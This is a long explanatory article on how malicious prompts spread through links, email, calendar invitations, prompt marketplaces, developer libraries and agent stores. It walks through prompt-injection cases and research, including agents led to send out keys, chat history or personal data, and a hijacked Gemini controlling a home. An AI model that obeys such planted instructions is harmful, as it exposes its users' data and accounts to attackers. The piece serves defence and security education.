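# How malicious prompts are distributed: prompt marketplaces, agent stores, public repositories and pull requests

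## What a poisoned prompt is and how it reaches an AI system

A prompt is any text that tells an AI model what to do, such as a question typed into a chat window, directions copied from a website, or a file that a program loads automatically. A poisoned prompt is one that somebody offers as useful but that contains instructions harmful to whoever uses it. People share prompts much as they share software, and attackers plant poisoned ones where people get them: in messages and links, prompt marketplaces and free prompt libraries, agent stores (public catalogues of add-ons and ready-made assistants), repositories (the folders where software projects keep their files and history), and changes that strangers propose to open-source projects.

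Most malicious prompts rely on prompt injection, which means getting a model to follow instructions planted by someone other than its user or operator. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published the third version of its list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, as they had in both earlier versions, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports relatively few recorded incidents.

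### How a model reads its context

A model bases its answer on its context, which is all the text in its current input, whoever wrote it. In a plain chat, the context holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's question and the conversation so far. It also includes any documents the user attaches and webpages the model looks up. The software joins these pieces into one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model only predicts the next token.

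Databases once had a similar-looking weakness called SQL injection. An attacker typed a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname, and the database ran it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine can never interpret a surname as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get such a fix, because nothing inside them corresponds to "data" or "instruction". In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The model may well follow it, since the recruiter's request and the candidate's sentence are both text that came earlier in the sequence.

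Developers wrap each piece of text in a tag that marks it as coming from the operator, the user, the model itself or a tool, and they train models to rank the tags by authority. A model should use text from a webpage as information but never follow instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how strongly these tags affect a model's internal states. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of four models, using identical passages of web text wrapped in each tag in turn, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they took messages that real users had written to chatbots and tagged them as tool output. The classifiers still gave a probability of 76 to 88% that the user was speaking, so the way a text sounded affected the models' internal states far more than its tag did.

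The same measure predicted whether an attack would work. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts against an agent that was summarising webpages, each containing a planted instruction to send out a private file. The success rate rose from 2% among attempts where the instruction least resembled user text in the model's internal state to 70% among those where it resembled user text most.

Models do resist many planted instructions. In another test by Ye and colleagues, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model except a small open one, where they succeeded 26% of the time. The researchers attribute this resistance to models remembering familiar attacks. They cite earlier work in which human testers who could keep adjusting their wording succeeded close to 100% of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. They leave open whether better training could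 teach models to tell reliably who is speaking, and their internal measurements cover only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. David C is more pessimistic. Either way, the safe assumption for someone deciding today whether to let a prompt in is that the model might follow any sentence in it.

### Who puts the text there

In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types into someone else's application. This stretches the definition above, but the usage is old and common. *Direct*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE, gives two purposes: to gain a foothold in the system, or to misuse the model itself, for example to produce harmful content. Direct injection appeared in September 2022 and mainly concerns the companies that run chatbots.

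Indirect injection followed in 2023 and made the user the victim rather than the attacker. The attacker puts text in a webpage, an email or a document and waits for an AI system to read it. The text may be invisible to the user, and MITRE's *Indirect* includes attacks on "an unwitting user" among its aims. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that this scales well because a single poisoned page can reach every user whose application retrieves it. MITRE also recognises injections that stay inactive until the user does something or some event occurs in the system.

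A victim can also supply the harmful prompt without knowing it. This is the usual case in marketplaces and stores, though it has no settled name. *ASPI* (2026) describes a small version called "human relay", in which an agent asks its user a question, the user looks up the answer in a shared document that an attacker has altered, and the user passes the attacker's instructions on with the answer. Someone who copies a whole prompt from a library does the same thing on a larger scale. MITRE's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers a related case, in which the victim triggers a poisoned add-on while working with an agent.

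*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) makes a related distinction between attackers who control content an agent happens to read and attackers who build components that people install. Those components include plugins, skills (folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that give an agent a new ability) and MCP servers (programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol).

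When a webpage carries the planted order, a defence can at least look for a mismatch between the tag, which marks the text as a tool's output, and the wording, which imitates a user. If the user pastes in a poisoned prompt, the software correctly tags all of it as the user's words, so even a model that always knew who was speaking would find no mismatch. Someone has to catch the poisoned prompt before it goes in, or limit what the model can do afterwards.

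### Three conditions for harm

A poisoned prompt does damage when it enters the model's context, the model follows it, and the agent has the access needed to carry it out. An agent here is an AI model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands or send messages.

A hypothetical prompt in a free library is titled "Meeting summary". It contains an instruction to write a short list of the decisions, the people responsible and the deadlines. A sentence near the end adds an instruction to send the files in the user's documents folder to an outside address. A user copies the whole prompt without reading that far and adds notes from a meeting.

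If the user pastes this into a chatbot without tools, the sentence enters the model's context. The model may ignore it, remark on it, or even write that it has sent the files. It can't have sent them, because it can produce only text and has no way to open the folder. The user gets a summary with an odd line in it, and the harm ends there unless the user acts on that line.

Now suppose the user gives the same text to an agent with access to files and the network. The agent writes the summary, but if the model takes the last sentence as part of the job, the agent also lists the folder, reads what is in it and sends it off. The user has allowed the agent to take each of these steps, and the summary itself may be excellent. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, lists this among the features that separate agents from plain chatbots: a series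 of authorised actions can cause harm even when none is harmful alone. Another feature is delay. An agent with a memory can take in an instruction weeks before acting on it, so an inspection on the day of the damage may find nothing.

If the sentence in the example were in the meeting notes, which a stranger sent, the attack would be indirect injection, and the model would have some chance of recognising that the order came from someone other than the user. If the agent could access files but not the network, the theft would fail, though an order to delete the files would still work. Theft requires exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination that Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", calls the "lethal trifecta". The agent in the example has all three, as does almost any assistant that handles both email and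 documents.

Access is the condition that a user or a company can control most reliably. A model follows a given sentence only with some probability, but an agent without network access cannot send a file however persuasive the sentence is. David C therefore tells designers to judge the possible damage as if they had handed the tools directly to the attacker.

### The promptware kill chain

The meeting summary attack is short, with the files sent out once the AI system takes in the text. In January 2026, Brodt and colleagues proposed a way to describe longer attacks that use "promptware", their term for prompts that behave like malware. They divide these attacks into a seven-stage "kill chain", a security term for the sequence of steps in an attack.

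1. *Initial access.* The planted text gets into the context. This is prompt injection proper.
2. *Privilege escalation.* The text gets the model to do something that its training or its operator's instructions would have made it refuse.
3. *Reconnaissance.* The text has the model look around for files, tools and stored data. In ordinary hacking this step comes before the break-in. Here it comes after, and the victim's own model does the work.
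4. *Persistence.* The instructions outlast the conversation. They may sit in a document that the application will retrieve again, or in the assistant's long-term memory, which enters every later conversation.
5. *Command and control.* The assistant keeps fetching fresh orders from the internet, so the attacker can change the goal. This stage depends on persistence.
6. *Lateral movement.* The attack spreads to other agents, users or programs, for instance by copying itself into outgoing email.
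7. *Actions on objective.* The attacker gets what the attack was for: stolen data, a payment, or code running on the victim's machine.

Attackers can skip or merge stages, and the researchers offer the scheme as an aid to thinking, without claiming that every attack fits it. The meeting summary example needs only the first and last stages. Agents routinely send files, so the attacker has no refusal to overcome. The list is useful to defenders mainly because it suggests places to intervene after the poisoned text has entered the system.

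Brodt and colleagues then applied the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the 3 cases from 2023 reached four stages, but 7 of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. The total is 22, although the paper's abstract gives "at least twenty-one". No case went beyond five stages, and only two achieved command and control through prompts alone. In one of these, in October 2024, instructions stored in ChatGPT's memory made it check a page on GitHub, the code-hosting site, for new commands. Coding assistants account for 7 of the 21 latest cases, which is unsurprising because they can run code and often have access to passwords and keys.

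The rise from two or three stages to four or five is better evidence of what skilled people can do to real products than of how often criminals do it. The researchers chose prominent cases, and many of them are demonstrations in which security specialists attacked a product to prove that they could. One was the Morris II worm of March 2024, which copied itself from one email assistant to the next. Exceptions include the user who persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency in November 2024.

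Going by the entry points in the researchers' table, the set also includes only two cases that began with a component the victim chose to install: a malicious MCP server in April 2025 and a skill file in January 2026. About seven others involved repositories or messages on GitHub, and most of the rest arrived through a webpage, email or shared document. None of the cases began in a prompt marketplace.

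### Poisoned prompts and jailbreak prompts

The second stage of the chain, privilege escalation, is also called jailbreaking, a term that causes a lot of confusion. Users willingly trade jailbreak prompts, which get a model past its rules, and the person who pastes one in knows what it is for and wants the effect. Doing so may wrong the company whose rules the user evades, or a third party, whereas the victim of a poisoned prompt is the person who pastes it in.

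A single text can be both a jailbreak and a poisoned prompt. An attacker may add a jailbreak to a poisoned prompt if the model would otherwise refuse the harmful step. Somebody looking for a jailbreak may well download one that has been tampered with, and is presumably less likely to question strange wording because they expect it. But neither requires the other, so a filter built to recognise jailbreak phrasing would let the meeting summary through, because every sentence in it politely requests something agents do all the time. David C is also wary of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

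### Publishing as an attack technique

MITRE classifies creating and publishing poisoned tools for AI agents as an attack technique in its own right, *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0104). These tools may contain a prompt injection. Adversaries can publish them on code-hosting sites such as GitHub and GitLab, package registries such as npm, dedicated sharing sites such as OpenClaw Hub, and servers that offer tools remotely. MITRE warns that such registries "may be largely unregulated and may contain many poisoned tools".

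That number is now out of date, though older security advice may still use it. In July 2026, a new release of MITRE's catalogue, *ATLAS* (2020), moved the text to a broader technique, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115). The part on agents is AML.T0115.002, AI Agent Tools. MITRE grades it "Realized", meaning that attackers have used it in real incidents.

The July release also distinguishes between poison in the description or instructions that the model reads, in the tool's code, and in the answers the tool returns while it runs. Poisoned code is an exception to the three conditions above, because it works without the model following any malicious instructions. MITRE gives the example of an email tool that sends the message as requested but silently adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. A reviewer who reads only the instructions or only the code will miss poison in the other.

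### Four questions for every channel

The differences between the channels matter more to a defender than the wording of any particular attack. Four questions cover most of these differences.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who can publish? | It determines how cheaply an attacker can place an item, and how easily the attacker can return after a ban. |
| Who checks? | If neither the store nor a maintainer (a person with the right to accept changes to a project) looks at the item, the whole task falls to the user. |
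| When does the text take effect? | Some text acts as soon as the model reads it, some on installation, and some only when a particular task comes up. |
| Can it change afterwards? | An approval covers the version that somebody looked at, and the version in use may be a different one. |

Recognising a publisher's name gives only partial assurance that an item is safe. MITRE describes adversaries who build a record of legitimate projects, downloads and favourable ratings before they release anything harmful, and such an account passes both human and automated checks. Human reviewers can also miss harmful text because an agent may receive a fuller description of a tool than the reviewer sees on screen.

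The best evidence on when attacks take effect comes from Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026). In *Agents of Chaos*, they reviewed 98 sources, identified 284 distinct attacks, and recorded where the attacker inserted the harmful material and what later activated it. In 28 attacks, the material was in outside content and acted as soon as the agent processed it. In 33, it was in a tool's description and acted when the agent chose or used the tool. Among attacks using skills, 11 took effect when the user installed, loaded or updated the skill, and 22 when code ran or the agent built something. These counts reflect what researchers have written about, and Truong-Le and colleagues warn against reading them as a measure of how often attacks occur in practice. They are still enough to show that a single test on the day of installation can miss an attack that activates later.

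In what MITRE's catalogue calls a "rug pull", an attacker publishes a harmless component, waits for people to adopt it, and then sends out a malicious update. This works because people look hardest at an item when they first consider it. MITRE grades this technique "Realized" too. Deleting a malicious listing from a store does not remove the copies that users have already installed.

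## Prompts that arrive by message, link or copy and paste

The simplest way to deliver a poisoned prompt is to send it to somebody. Anyone with an email account, a website or a small advertising budget can do this, and no store or maintainer reviews the text. Some of these attacks target the assistant, while others target the person, using an AI company's website to make instructions look trustworthy so that the victim carries them out by hand. Better-trained models help only against attacks on the assistant.

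### A "useful prompt" to paste

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a test the company ran on its own staff in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee and asked them, as a favour, to run an attached prompt that was ready to paste into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Coding agents usually work with the developer's own access rights. The prompt read like routine set-up work, but one step was to read the file holding the employee's keys to Amazon's cloud service and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt, and in 25 repeat runs Claude sent the keys out 24 times.

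The employee saw an ordinary request from a colleague, and the agent received a list of tasks from its own user, so Anthropic's model-level defences had nothing to flag. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. The test involved only one employee and one prompt, so it can't be used to estimate how many people would fall for such an email, but if someone does, the model is unlikely to stop the theft.

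When staff shared the prompt on Slack to discuss it, someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack and could pick it up. The team added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if one did.

A user can also paste text they didn't mean to copy. In *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, Willison (2023) described a trick by Roman Samoilenko in which a webpage added instructions to any text a visitor copied. If the visitor pasted the result into ChatGPT without rereading it, the instructions could leak chat data through an image too small to notice. OpenAI began to mitigate this in December 2023, eight months later.

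### Links that fill in the prompt

Most major assistants accept links that contain a prompt in the address. Clicking one opens the assistant with the prompt already entered, and depending on the product, the prompt either runs immediately or waits for the user to press Enter. Many websites use these links for "Summarize with AI" buttons. A visitor who clicks the button expects a summary, but the assistant receives whatever the site's owner wrote, as if the visitor had typed it.

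Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. A typical prompt combined a request to summarise an article with an instruction to remember the site as a trusted source. The most aggressive ones added a paragraph of advertising copy. All the companies were real businesses, and one of them sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a software package called CiteMET, which marketers with little technical skill can add to a website.

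Microsoft gives the invented example of a finance director who clicks such a button on a blog and, weeks later, asks the assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant recommends the blog's owner, and the director has no reason to connect the two events. Many of these sites also carry comments from strangers, and an assistant that has stored the site as an authority may give those comments more weight.

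Microsoft's figures count attempts, and the company found that their success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot, its own assistant.

Security researchers have shown that similar links can steal data. Varonis' *Reprompt* describes an attack in which one click on a genuine Microsoft link could start stealing personal data from the consumer version of Copilot. The theft could continue after the victim closed the chat. Varonis reported the flaw on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026, according to BeyondMachines' *Reprompt*. Mascellino's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (August 2026) reported that a crafted link could also make Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software, leak company data. Atlassian has fixed that flaw.

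*Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes a more elaborate attack on Claude's website. A link filled the text box with a harmless-looking prompt and hidden text, and Claude received both when the user pressed Enter. The hidden text instructed Claude to search the user's past conversations for sensitive material, save it to a file and upload the file to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude's sandbox (the isolated environment where it runs code) restricted outside connections but allowed those to Anthropic's servers, so the upload went through. A separate flaw on claude.com let an attacker buy a Google advertisement that displayed Anthropic's address but led to the malicious link. Anthropic had fixed the injection flaw but was still working on the other two when Luz published.

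### Calendar invitations

A calendar invitation can carry a malicious prompt to an assistant without the user clicking anything. Some calendar apps add invitations before the user accepts them, so a stranger can put a meeting on the user's calendar with a description of any length. The user sees one more entry, but an assistant with calendar access receives the full description when it looks up the day's events.

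*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that text planted by an attacker could hijack Google's assistant, Gemini. The attacker could take the user's emails, delete calendar events, stream video of the user over Zoom, and open the windows and switch on the boiler in the user's home. According to The Decoder's *Attackers can hijack Google Gemini with a simple prompt*, the planted text took effect when the user asked Gemini for help. The attacker therefore relied only on people using the assistant as intended.

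### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have noticed this research. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) describes sellers on closed forums advertising tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and webpages with planted instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Some uses were much further along than others.

| Where the planted text sits | What the attacker wants | Stage in July 2026 |
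|---|---|---|
| Scam webpage | Make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve the page | Seen in a real attack |
| Email | Make a mail assistant act on text the recipient cannot see | Under test; not yet seen regularly or at scale |
| PDF attachment | Make an agent send out the user's spreadsheets | Under test; may not work |
| Calendar invitation | Make an agent upload financial data, then delete the planted text | Tool on sale, with a sample invitation |
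| Online advertisement | Make a browsing agent steal passwords | Planned |

The one real attack, taken from earlier work by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, targeted an automated reviewer. The calendar tool goes further than the Gemini study, because a mail agent that automatically summarises new invitations could process the planted text before the user asks for anything. The PDF was an ordinary non-disclosure agreement with an added instruction, and VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines, did not flag it.

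There is little evidence of victims. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reported a handful of confirmed prompt injection victims in May. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, noted in November that Proofpoint had not established widespread exploitation. Proofpoint guesses that criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well.

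### AI pages that deceive the reader

Much of that deception now relies on the reputation of AI companies. In a ClickFix attack, a webpage presents a fake problem and a command that supposedly solves it, and the victim copies and runs the command. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) notes that relying on a human action can help the attack get past conventional defences. In a version that the security company ESET calls "AIfix", the attacker publishes the page on an AI company's own domain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all let users publish generated content on their domains.

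In one of ESET's cases, someone looking for Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software on Macs, clicked a Google advertisement and landed on a claude.ai page with instructions to open the Terminal and paste in a command. The command installed an infostealer (malware that collects passwords, keys and wallets and sends them to the attacker). The victim saw what looked like a help page at a respectable address, and the attack didn't involve the victim's own assistant, if they had one. These pages carry notices such as "user-generated" and "unverified", but people often miss or ignore them.

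Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* follows one operation from 8 April to 14 June 2026. The attackers bought Google ads aimed mainly at people searching for AI development tools. The ads first led to fake download pages on a free hosting service. From 6 May the attackers moved to shared Claude conversations, some under the name "Apple Support", that contained a command to install an infostealer. Trend Micro's counts total about 2,530 visits, roughly 630 of them to claude.ai. Trend Micro calls the visitors victims, but many may never have run the command. Anthropic banned the accounts and disabled the conversations after Trend Micro reported them.

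Attackers can also spread malware without a command. *LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026) describes a page on chatgpt.com that looked like an outage notice, with a button to download the desktop app instead. The button led to a copy of OpenAI's download page on another domain. That domain offered malware to people but showed an unrelated company's website to an automated scanner.

ESET (2026) recorded 108% more ClickFix detections in the six months to May 2026 than in the six months before, though detections remained below their early 2025 peak. The figure covers every kind of ClickFix, so the share due to AI-themed pages is unknown.

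An attack can also manipulate the assistant first and then use it to deceive the user. Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* describes a user who uploads a document containing planted instructions and makes an innocent request, such as help understanding a finance report. The assistant follows the instructions and generates a phishing page tailored to that user. Because the user made the request and trusts the assistant, the usual warnings about messages from strangers are of little use.

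### What a recipient can do

Four precautions stop many of these attacks, though each has gaps.

1. Read the whole text before using it, preferably in a plain text editor, which also exposes anything a website added during copying. Microsoft suggests looking for words such as "remember", "always" and "from now on". Reading fails when the reader can't judge what a step does, as may have happened in Anthropic's test, where the theft sat among routine set-up tasks. It also fails when the text box leaves part of the prompt out, as in Claudy Day, or when the prompt is deliberately unreadable, as some in public libraries are.

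2. Expand the link before clicking. On a computer, hovering over it usually reveals the full address, including any prompt written into it. Companies can search their email and click records for links to assistants that contain words like "remember" or "trusted source", though an attacker can choose other words. A genuine domain proves little, since Reprompt and the AIfix pages both used one. Opening the page can itself be dangerous: Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, describes a flaw, since fixed, through which a shared ChatGPT link could expose a signed-in visitor's private data. Anyone who wants a summary can avoid the button by opening the assistant separately and typing the request.

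3. Try the prompt in an assistant without tools or memory. This is harder than it sounds, because Claudy Day worked in a standard session to which the user had added nothing. Past conversations and the ability to run code came with the product. A separate account with an empty history and those features turned off is safer. Even then a clean trial is weak evidence, since an instruction to steal files does nothing where there are no files. One of Anthropic's 25 runs also ended without a theft, on a machine where the other 24 succeeded.

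4. Refuse any command you cannot explain. Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude Code install pages hit Windows and Mac users with infostealers* advises checking commands against official documentation, and typing them by hand so that nothing hidden comes along with the copied text. Developers are a difficult case because they install legitimate tools with very similar commands every week. The fake outage page had no command to refuse, and a fake job test sent as a repository may need the victim only to open it. Downloads should therefore come from the maker's own site, reached without an advertisement.

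These precautions don't help with a calendar invitation that the recipient never opens. The user can instead stop the calendar from automatically adding strangers' events, if it has that setting, or deny the assistant access to the calendar. Anyone who has clicked a suspicious "summarise" button should look through the assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. For pasted prompts, Anthropic concluded that the only reliable defence was to keep the keys out of the agent's reach and block its connections to unapproved addresses, whatever the user had asked for.

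## Prompts bought in marketplaces or taken from public prompt libraries

People also buy prompts on marketplaces for a few dollars, copy them from free libraries, or load them directly into a program. Someone who has searched for a prompt wants it to work, so they may be less suspicious of it than of an unexpected email. They may even expect strange wording, because they want something they couldn't have written themselves. Marketplaces mostly sell text, but some libraries for software developers also distribute settings, which can do harm even when the text of the prompt is harmless.

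### How a paid marketplace works

PromptBase, a British marketplace, offers more than 310,000 prompts for text, image and video models, according to the software review site G2. According to a product listing on Slashdot, a seller can upload a prompt and link an account with Stripe, a payment company, in two minutes, but the prompt must then pass a review.

PromptBase's *Prompt Submission Guidelines* describe that review in detail. Staff run the prompt and decline it if the output doesn't resemble the seller's examples. The seller supplies the test input, a copy of the prompt with all the blanks filled in. Reviewers also reject prompts that are too simple, too narrow, not in English or full of gibberish, and an AI system compares each submission with existing listings to catch copies. One rule excludes prompts that could hurt people, such as those that give medical advice or promote illegal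 activity, and another excludes prompts that exploit a model to do unintended things. A prompt that stole data would presumably break both rules, but the guidelines don't mention any check for hidden instructions or data theft.

Before paying, a buyer can see the description, sample outputs and ratings, but the prompt's text appears in the buyer's account only after the purchase. This makes commercial sense because the text is the product. PromptBase even declines prompts that a buyer could guess from the title. Its buyers also get a guide by the seller, a direct chat with the seller and any future updates to the prompt. The company promises a full refund if the prompt doesn't work as advertised, but the buyer has to describe the problem and send examples of the output.

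The review, the ratings and the refund all depend mainly on what the prompt produces. The "Meeting summary" prompt from the first section would do well on all three because it writes a good summary. A reviewer who ran it in an assistant without access to private files would see nothing go wrong. An instruction that takes effect only when the user raises a certain subject could stay inactive during the review, since the seller chooses the test input.

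Much of what PromptBase sells poses little danger. Its best-selling category is mainly image and video styles, and an image generator without access to files or messages gives an attacker nothing to steal. The danger grows when a buyer pastes a text prompt into an assistant that can read their email, and grows again when they save it as standing instructions, usually called a *system prompt*. *System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) points out that a poisoned system prompt can affect every later exchange. An attacker can write one from scratch and spread it much like a phishing message, though the evidence for this comes from laboratory experiments. Users can also get ready-made standing instructions as custom GPTs from agent stores.

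Ratings help less with obscure prompts. In February 2026, PromptBase (2026) launched a subscription that gives buyers ten downloads a month and lets sellers earn money from prompts that don't sell often. Few earlier buyers will have read these prompts and had a chance to report problems.

### The Imprompter experiment

Reading a prompt after buying it helps only if the text is readable. *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical job applicant, Alice, who looks for a prompt to improve her cover letter on PromptBase or ShareGPT, a site where people share prompts and chats. She finds one that is a jumble of words, symbols and different alphabets. She pastes it into her assistant with her letter, gets an empty reply and moves on to another prompt. Meanwhile, the assistant has picked out her personal details and sent them to the attacker by loading an invisible image.

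The researchers tested such prompts on two real assistants, LeChat from the French company Mistral and the Chinese ChatGLM. They first used prompts designed to leak keywords from 98 ordinary conversations. LeChat produced a working command to send data out in 85% of them and ChatGLM in 99%. The researchers then tried to extract personal details from 25 conversations about job, visa and similar applications, and compared the unreadable prompts with a plain English version of the same request.

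| Assistant and prompt | Conversations with a working command to send data | Share of the items sent that were personal details | Share of the personal details that got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat, unreadable | 100% | 70% | 41% |
| LeChat, plain English | 44% | 80% | 48% |
| ChatGLM, unreadable | 92% | 35% | 63% |
| ChatGLM, plain English | 40% | 89% | 48% |

The last two columns cover only the conversations in which the command worked. The unreadable prompts concealed their purpose and more than doubled the chance of a leak, but the data they sent was less accurate. The ChatGLM row shows the better of two unreadable prompts. The other sent data almost every time but never included a personal detail. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of nearly 80% for LeChat, but the corresponding figure on LeChat itself was 70%. The abstract's figure is close to the prompt's result on a copy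 of the model that the researchers ran themselves.

Fu and colleagues told Mistral about the problem on 9 September 2024. Mistral rated it as medium severity and four days later stopped LeChat from loading external images. The researchers confirmed that this worked. They contacted ChatGLM's developers on 18 September and had to try several times. Those developers had only just begun work on the problem when the paper came out in October. Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, wrote that all chat products should restrict images as Mistral had.

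The experiment is more than two years old. Its prompts targeted particular models, and the researchers relied on openly released versions of similar models. They did not know whether the method would work on products without an open counterpart. Mistral's fix also blocked only one way of sending data out, and assistants have since gained others. Willison's *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* include a 2026 entry about Claude's tool for fetching webpages. The tool was designed to prevent this sort of leak, but researcher Ayush Paul found a flaw in it. Claudy Day, described in the previous section, got data out through Anthropic's own servers.

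PromptBase would be a poor place to sell Alice's prompt today because its current guidelines exclude gibberish and languages other than English, and an empty reply would fail the output test. A free library or a social media post would suit the attacker better. Fu and colleagues doubt that automatic filters for unnatural text would be reliable, partly because some harmless prompts tuned by software look just as strange. An individual user, though, loses very little by refusing every prompt they can't read.

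### AgentSmith: a prompt with its own server

LangSmith is a LangChain platform for building, testing and monitoring applications that use language models. Developers can share prompts and ready-made agents in its public library, called Prompt Hub or LangChain Hub. An entry can include the settings needed to run it, such as which server receives the user's request. Developers have good reasons to change that setting, such as to try a prompt on another company's model.

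In June 2025, the security company Noma Security disclosed an attack that used this feature, which it named AgentSmith and which had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The attacker published an agent whose settings sent all requests through the attacker's own server (The Hacker News, 2025). When a user found the agent in the library, clicked "Try It" and typed a question, the server received the question, any attached documents or images, and the user's OpenAI API key (the password a program uses to access OpenAI's models, which OpenAI also uses for billing). If the user copied the agent into their company's account, the setting came with it and the leak continued.

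The attack didn't require the model to follow a malicious instruction, so better training or a careful reading of the prompt's wording wouldn't have helped. *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* (Alger, 2025) reports that the attacker's server could also pose as the model and choose what the user saw in reply. With the stolen key, an attacker could run up bills or look for other data in the victim's OpenAI account.

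Noma reported the flaw on 29 October 2024 and LangChain deployed a fix on 6 November, more than seven months before the public heard about it. LangSmith now warns users who try to copy an agent with a custom proxy (an intermediate server that handles the requests) and displays a banner on the agent's page. Alger reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, but LangChain's own statement is a little less clear. According to BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data*, the company said that the flaw affected only people who chose to use malicious public prompts, "a small subset of our user base", which could mean a few victims or none.

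### CVE-2026-45134: prompts that a program loads

A warning on a webpage does not protect an application that downloads prompts automatically. Developers often have their applications fetch a prompt from the library by name, so that they can change its wording without rewriting the application. GitHub's *GHSA-3644-Q5CJ-C5C7* (2026), an advisory published on 13 May, describes a flaw in the LangSmith software that does the fetching. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-45134, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, gives it a severity of 7.1.

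The software downloaded a file, often called a manifest, and used it to build the components that would run the prompt. It handled the file the same way whether it came from the developer's own organisation or a stranger. OSV therefore advises developers to treat a prompt's contents as "executable configuration rather than plain text".

| What the file can contain | What a stranger could do with it |
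|---|---|
| The address of the model's server, or a proxy | Receive the application's requests, including confidential text and sometimes keys |
| Standing instructions and templates | Plant a prompt injection or change how the application behaves |
| The model's name and parameters | Change the quality or style of the answers |
| Ready-made software components | Have the application build them with settings the stranger has chosen |
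| References to secrets | Read values such as passwords from the machine's environment, if the developer has switched that option on |

An application was at risk if it fetched a public prompt from a malicious or hijacked account and nobody checked the contents before using it. Its users might never know that it relied on the library. For example, a customer service assistant could send customers' questions to an attacker because its developer had used a well-written but malicious template.

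LangChain fixed the flaw in version 0.8.0 of the software for Python and version 0.6.0 for JavaScript and TypeScript. These versions refuse to fetch another account's public prompt unless the developer sets `dangerously_pull_public_prompt`, or its JavaScript equivalent, to confirm that they accept content from outside their organisation. OSV advises developers to set this option only after reviewing the prompt itself, because trusting the account that published it is not enough. The software can't check whether anyone has reviewed the prompt. Once the option is set, the application may also accept later versions from the same publisher, unless the code requests a fixed version.

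The option doesn't apply to prompts from the developer's own organisation. An attacker who steals an employee's LangSmith key could replace one of those prompts, and every application that uses it would load the new version without a warning. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2555* (2026) also lists the flaw under the separate `langchain` package, so developers who use that package should check their versions too.

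### How much evidence there is of real attacks

Nobody appears to have documented a real attack through a paid prompt marketplace. Fu and colleagues named PromptBase as a place an attacker might post a prompt, but they ran their prompts directly on the assistants. AgentSmith was a demonstration on a free library, and the advisories on CVE-2026-45134 describe what an attacker could do but report no victims.

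Few cases of prompt injection have been recorded, but attacks through websites are better documented. Unit 42 found malicious sites with planted instructions in actual use, some meant to trigger unauthorised transactions or destroy data.

The most likely explanation is that criminals have easier options, such as putting a malicious prompt on a webpage, which requires no approval or buyers. A dishonest seller on PromptBase has to pass a review and then wait for people to buy the prompt, and many buyers will use it in an image generator.

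However, attacks through a marketplace would be hard to notice. Alice saw an empty reply and assumed that the prompt was bad, and AgentSmith's victims saw no sign that anyone was intercepting their data. Outside researchers can download free prompts in bulk and search them for malicious instructions, but they would have to buy a marketplace's prompts to read them. Given the lack of known cases, it is reasonable for a company to worry about other channels first, but giving an unread prompt access to a mailbox is still risky.

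### What to do with a bought or shared prompt

The first precaution is to separate a prompt's text from its settings. A prompt from PromptBase is normally just text to copy. With a prompt from a developer library, users can copy the wording into a new prompt and choose the model, server and tools themselves. Reusing the original settings safely requires checking every web address in them and knowing who runs each server. It is safer to leave `include_model` and `secrets_from_env` off when fetching public prompts from LangSmith. The first widens the range of components that a prompt can load, and the second lets it read secrets from the machine.

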